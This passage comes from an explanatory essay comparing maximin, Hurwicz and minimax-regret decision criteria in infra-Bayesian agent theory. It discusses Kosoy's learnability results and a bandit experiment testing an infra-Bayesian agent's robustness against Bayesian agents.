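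The method works because B's lowest value over the new set equals its Hurwicz score, while no other act's lowest value can exceed its own Hurwicz score. The other acts can fall short of their scores because the new prior was chosen to favour B and may not be the most favourable one for them. However, he had to know that the Hurwicz criterion selected B before he could build the new set, so the result cannot help him choose. A prior fitted to a minimax-regret choice afterwards has the same limitation.

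Kosoy adds that some agents can change the set with little effect on how strongly they favour simple hypotheses. This holds if the agent gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability, its utility function is also simple, and t is not too small. Such an agent loses little by using maximin even if it accepts the Hurwicz criterion. Kosoy did not offer this as an argument for accepting either rule.

### Rules that an agent can learn to follow

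In a second note, Kosoy asked whether maximin could be justified by the fact that an agent can learn to follow it. In this setup, a record consists of the agent's actions and observations over a few steps, starting at a random moment in its life. Each policy, combined with a hypothesis, gives a set of probability distributions over such records. A decision rule is any continuous function that scores this set. Maximin, for example, scores the set by the lowest expected reward among its distributions.

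A class of hypotheses is *learnable* under a rule if there are policies that do almost as well as possible whichever hypothesis in the class is true. The gap between a policy's score and the best score available to someone who knew the true hypothesis must shrink to zero as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future.

Kosoy states that under maximin, an agent can learn a broad class of environments that have finitely many states and are "communicating". Roughly, the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Weaker conditions are enough, such as always being able to return to the starting point. The result also assumes finitely many actions and observations, and hypotheses that are sets of distributions without offsets.

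Many other rules fail this test. For instance, adding the worst cases for two different reward functions gives a rule that is not learnable in general. But every mixture of the best and worst cases for a single reward function passes. Any rule that never gives a lower score to a larger set of distributions also passes, though Kosoy finds these rules uninteresting because they let the agent assume that nature will cooperate. Kosoy left open whether any other rules pass, and suggested that if none do, that would be a new kind of justification for maximin.

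Minimax regret sometimes passes the test too. If the manufacturer finds out each year whether demand grew, he can work out his regret from what he did and what he saw. He can then treat minus his regret as the reward and apply maximin to that, which is the same as minimising his highest expected regret. Any result that holds for maximin with an arbitrary reward function also holds for this one. An agent that sees only the result of its own action cannot calculate its regret this way, and Kosoy's rules do not obviously allow a comparison with what other acts would have earned.

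Learnability is a sensible requirement for an agent that will face similar situations many times, but like other long-run guarantees, it has little bearing on an irreversible choice.

### Testing infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian learner and compared it with Bayesian ones. They first confirmed that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when its beliefs contain a single distribution.

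In Aryal and colleagues' first test of Knightian uncertainty, an infra-Bayesian agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that pay 1 or 0. The first arm's probability of paying is between 0.3 and 0.7, the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8, and both can change at every step. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a step. Its regret can reach 0.3 a step, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, while always picking the first arm can lead to a regret of 0.5. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret would too, so the test can't be used to distinguish between these criteria.

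In the second test, one arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. Nothing else can happen in a safe world, but in a risky world the better-paying arm sometimes makes the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more often but none to whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues scored each agent by its cumulative expected regret against the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

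| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the act with the highest expected value. Bayesian agents that instead act on a hypothesis drawn at random from their current beliefs did almost as badly when they wrongly expected risky worlds to be rare, with a median regret of 595.2.

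The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the worst results without needing an estimate of how common risky worlds were. The Bayesian with an accurate estimate did equally well when most worlds were risky and far better when most were safe. Judging from the figures, each run appears to have lasted 100 rounds, and the trap appears to have gone off 1 per cent of the time. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds in a typical safe world.

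The misinformed Bayesian failed partly because its prior was so extreme. Once an agent knows which arm pays more often, choosing that arm gains 0.4 a round in a safe world and loses 9.6 on average in a risky one. An expected-utility maximiser would therefore avoid that arm if it thought the probability of a risky world was above 4 per cent. An agent that gave the two kinds of world equal probability, as Laplace's rule would, would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one.

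Minimax regret also favours caution here. Avoiding the better-paying arm for 100 rounds leads to a regret of at most 40, while choosing it every time could lead to a regret of 960. The experiments therefore show that worst-case reasoning can protect an agent from a confident mistake about the odds, and how much payoff the agent gives up when there was no mistake. They don't support maximin over minimax regret. The score is a form of regret, and as with the planner's treatment rules, someone who cared only about the lowest payoff would have used a different score.

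### Four senses of "natural"

Kosoy and Pathak write that maxmin expected utility follows from "natural axioms on preferences", referring to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. A criterion can be natural in at least four senses, and minimax regret has a comparable claim to each.

| Sense of "natural" | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary relabelling or rescaling leaves the choice unchanged | Yes for the names of the states and for one zero and unit used throughout; no for a separate zero in each state | The same, and also yes for a separate zero in each state; no for a separate unit |
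| Only this criterion satisfies certain axioms | Yes, with a strong condition on adding acts and a weak one on independence | Yes, with a weak condition on adding acts and a strong one on independence |
| It gives a guarantee | The highest possible minimum payoff | The smallest possible maximum shortfall from the best available payoff |
| An agent can learn to follow it | Yes, if mistakes are reversible, as for every mixture of best and worst cases | Yes under the same conditions, if the agent's observations reveal its regret |

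The infra-Bayesian arguments mainly concern guarantees and learning. Under the stated assumptions, they establish that maximin is a natural criterion for both, but they do not show that it is the only one. They also show that the guarantees can hold even when no hypothesis describes the world completely, which is a substantial advantage over Bayesian methods whose guarantees require a true hypothesis.

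The arguments give little support to the claim about relabelling and rescaling. Choosing by the lowest value of m plus b still requires comparing payoff levels across states, and the offsets b make that comparison more important.

A negative answer to Kosoy's open question would support maximin in the second sense, with learnability as one of the axioms. But it would not rule out any value of t from 0 to 1, or the rules based on the assumption that nature will cooperate. To reach maximin, one would still have to set t to 1 or rely on the reduction that turns a Hurwicz agent into a maximin agent with different priors. In the manufacturer's case, that reduction narrowed his range from 0.1–0.5 to 0.1–0.3, although he had learned nothing new about demand.
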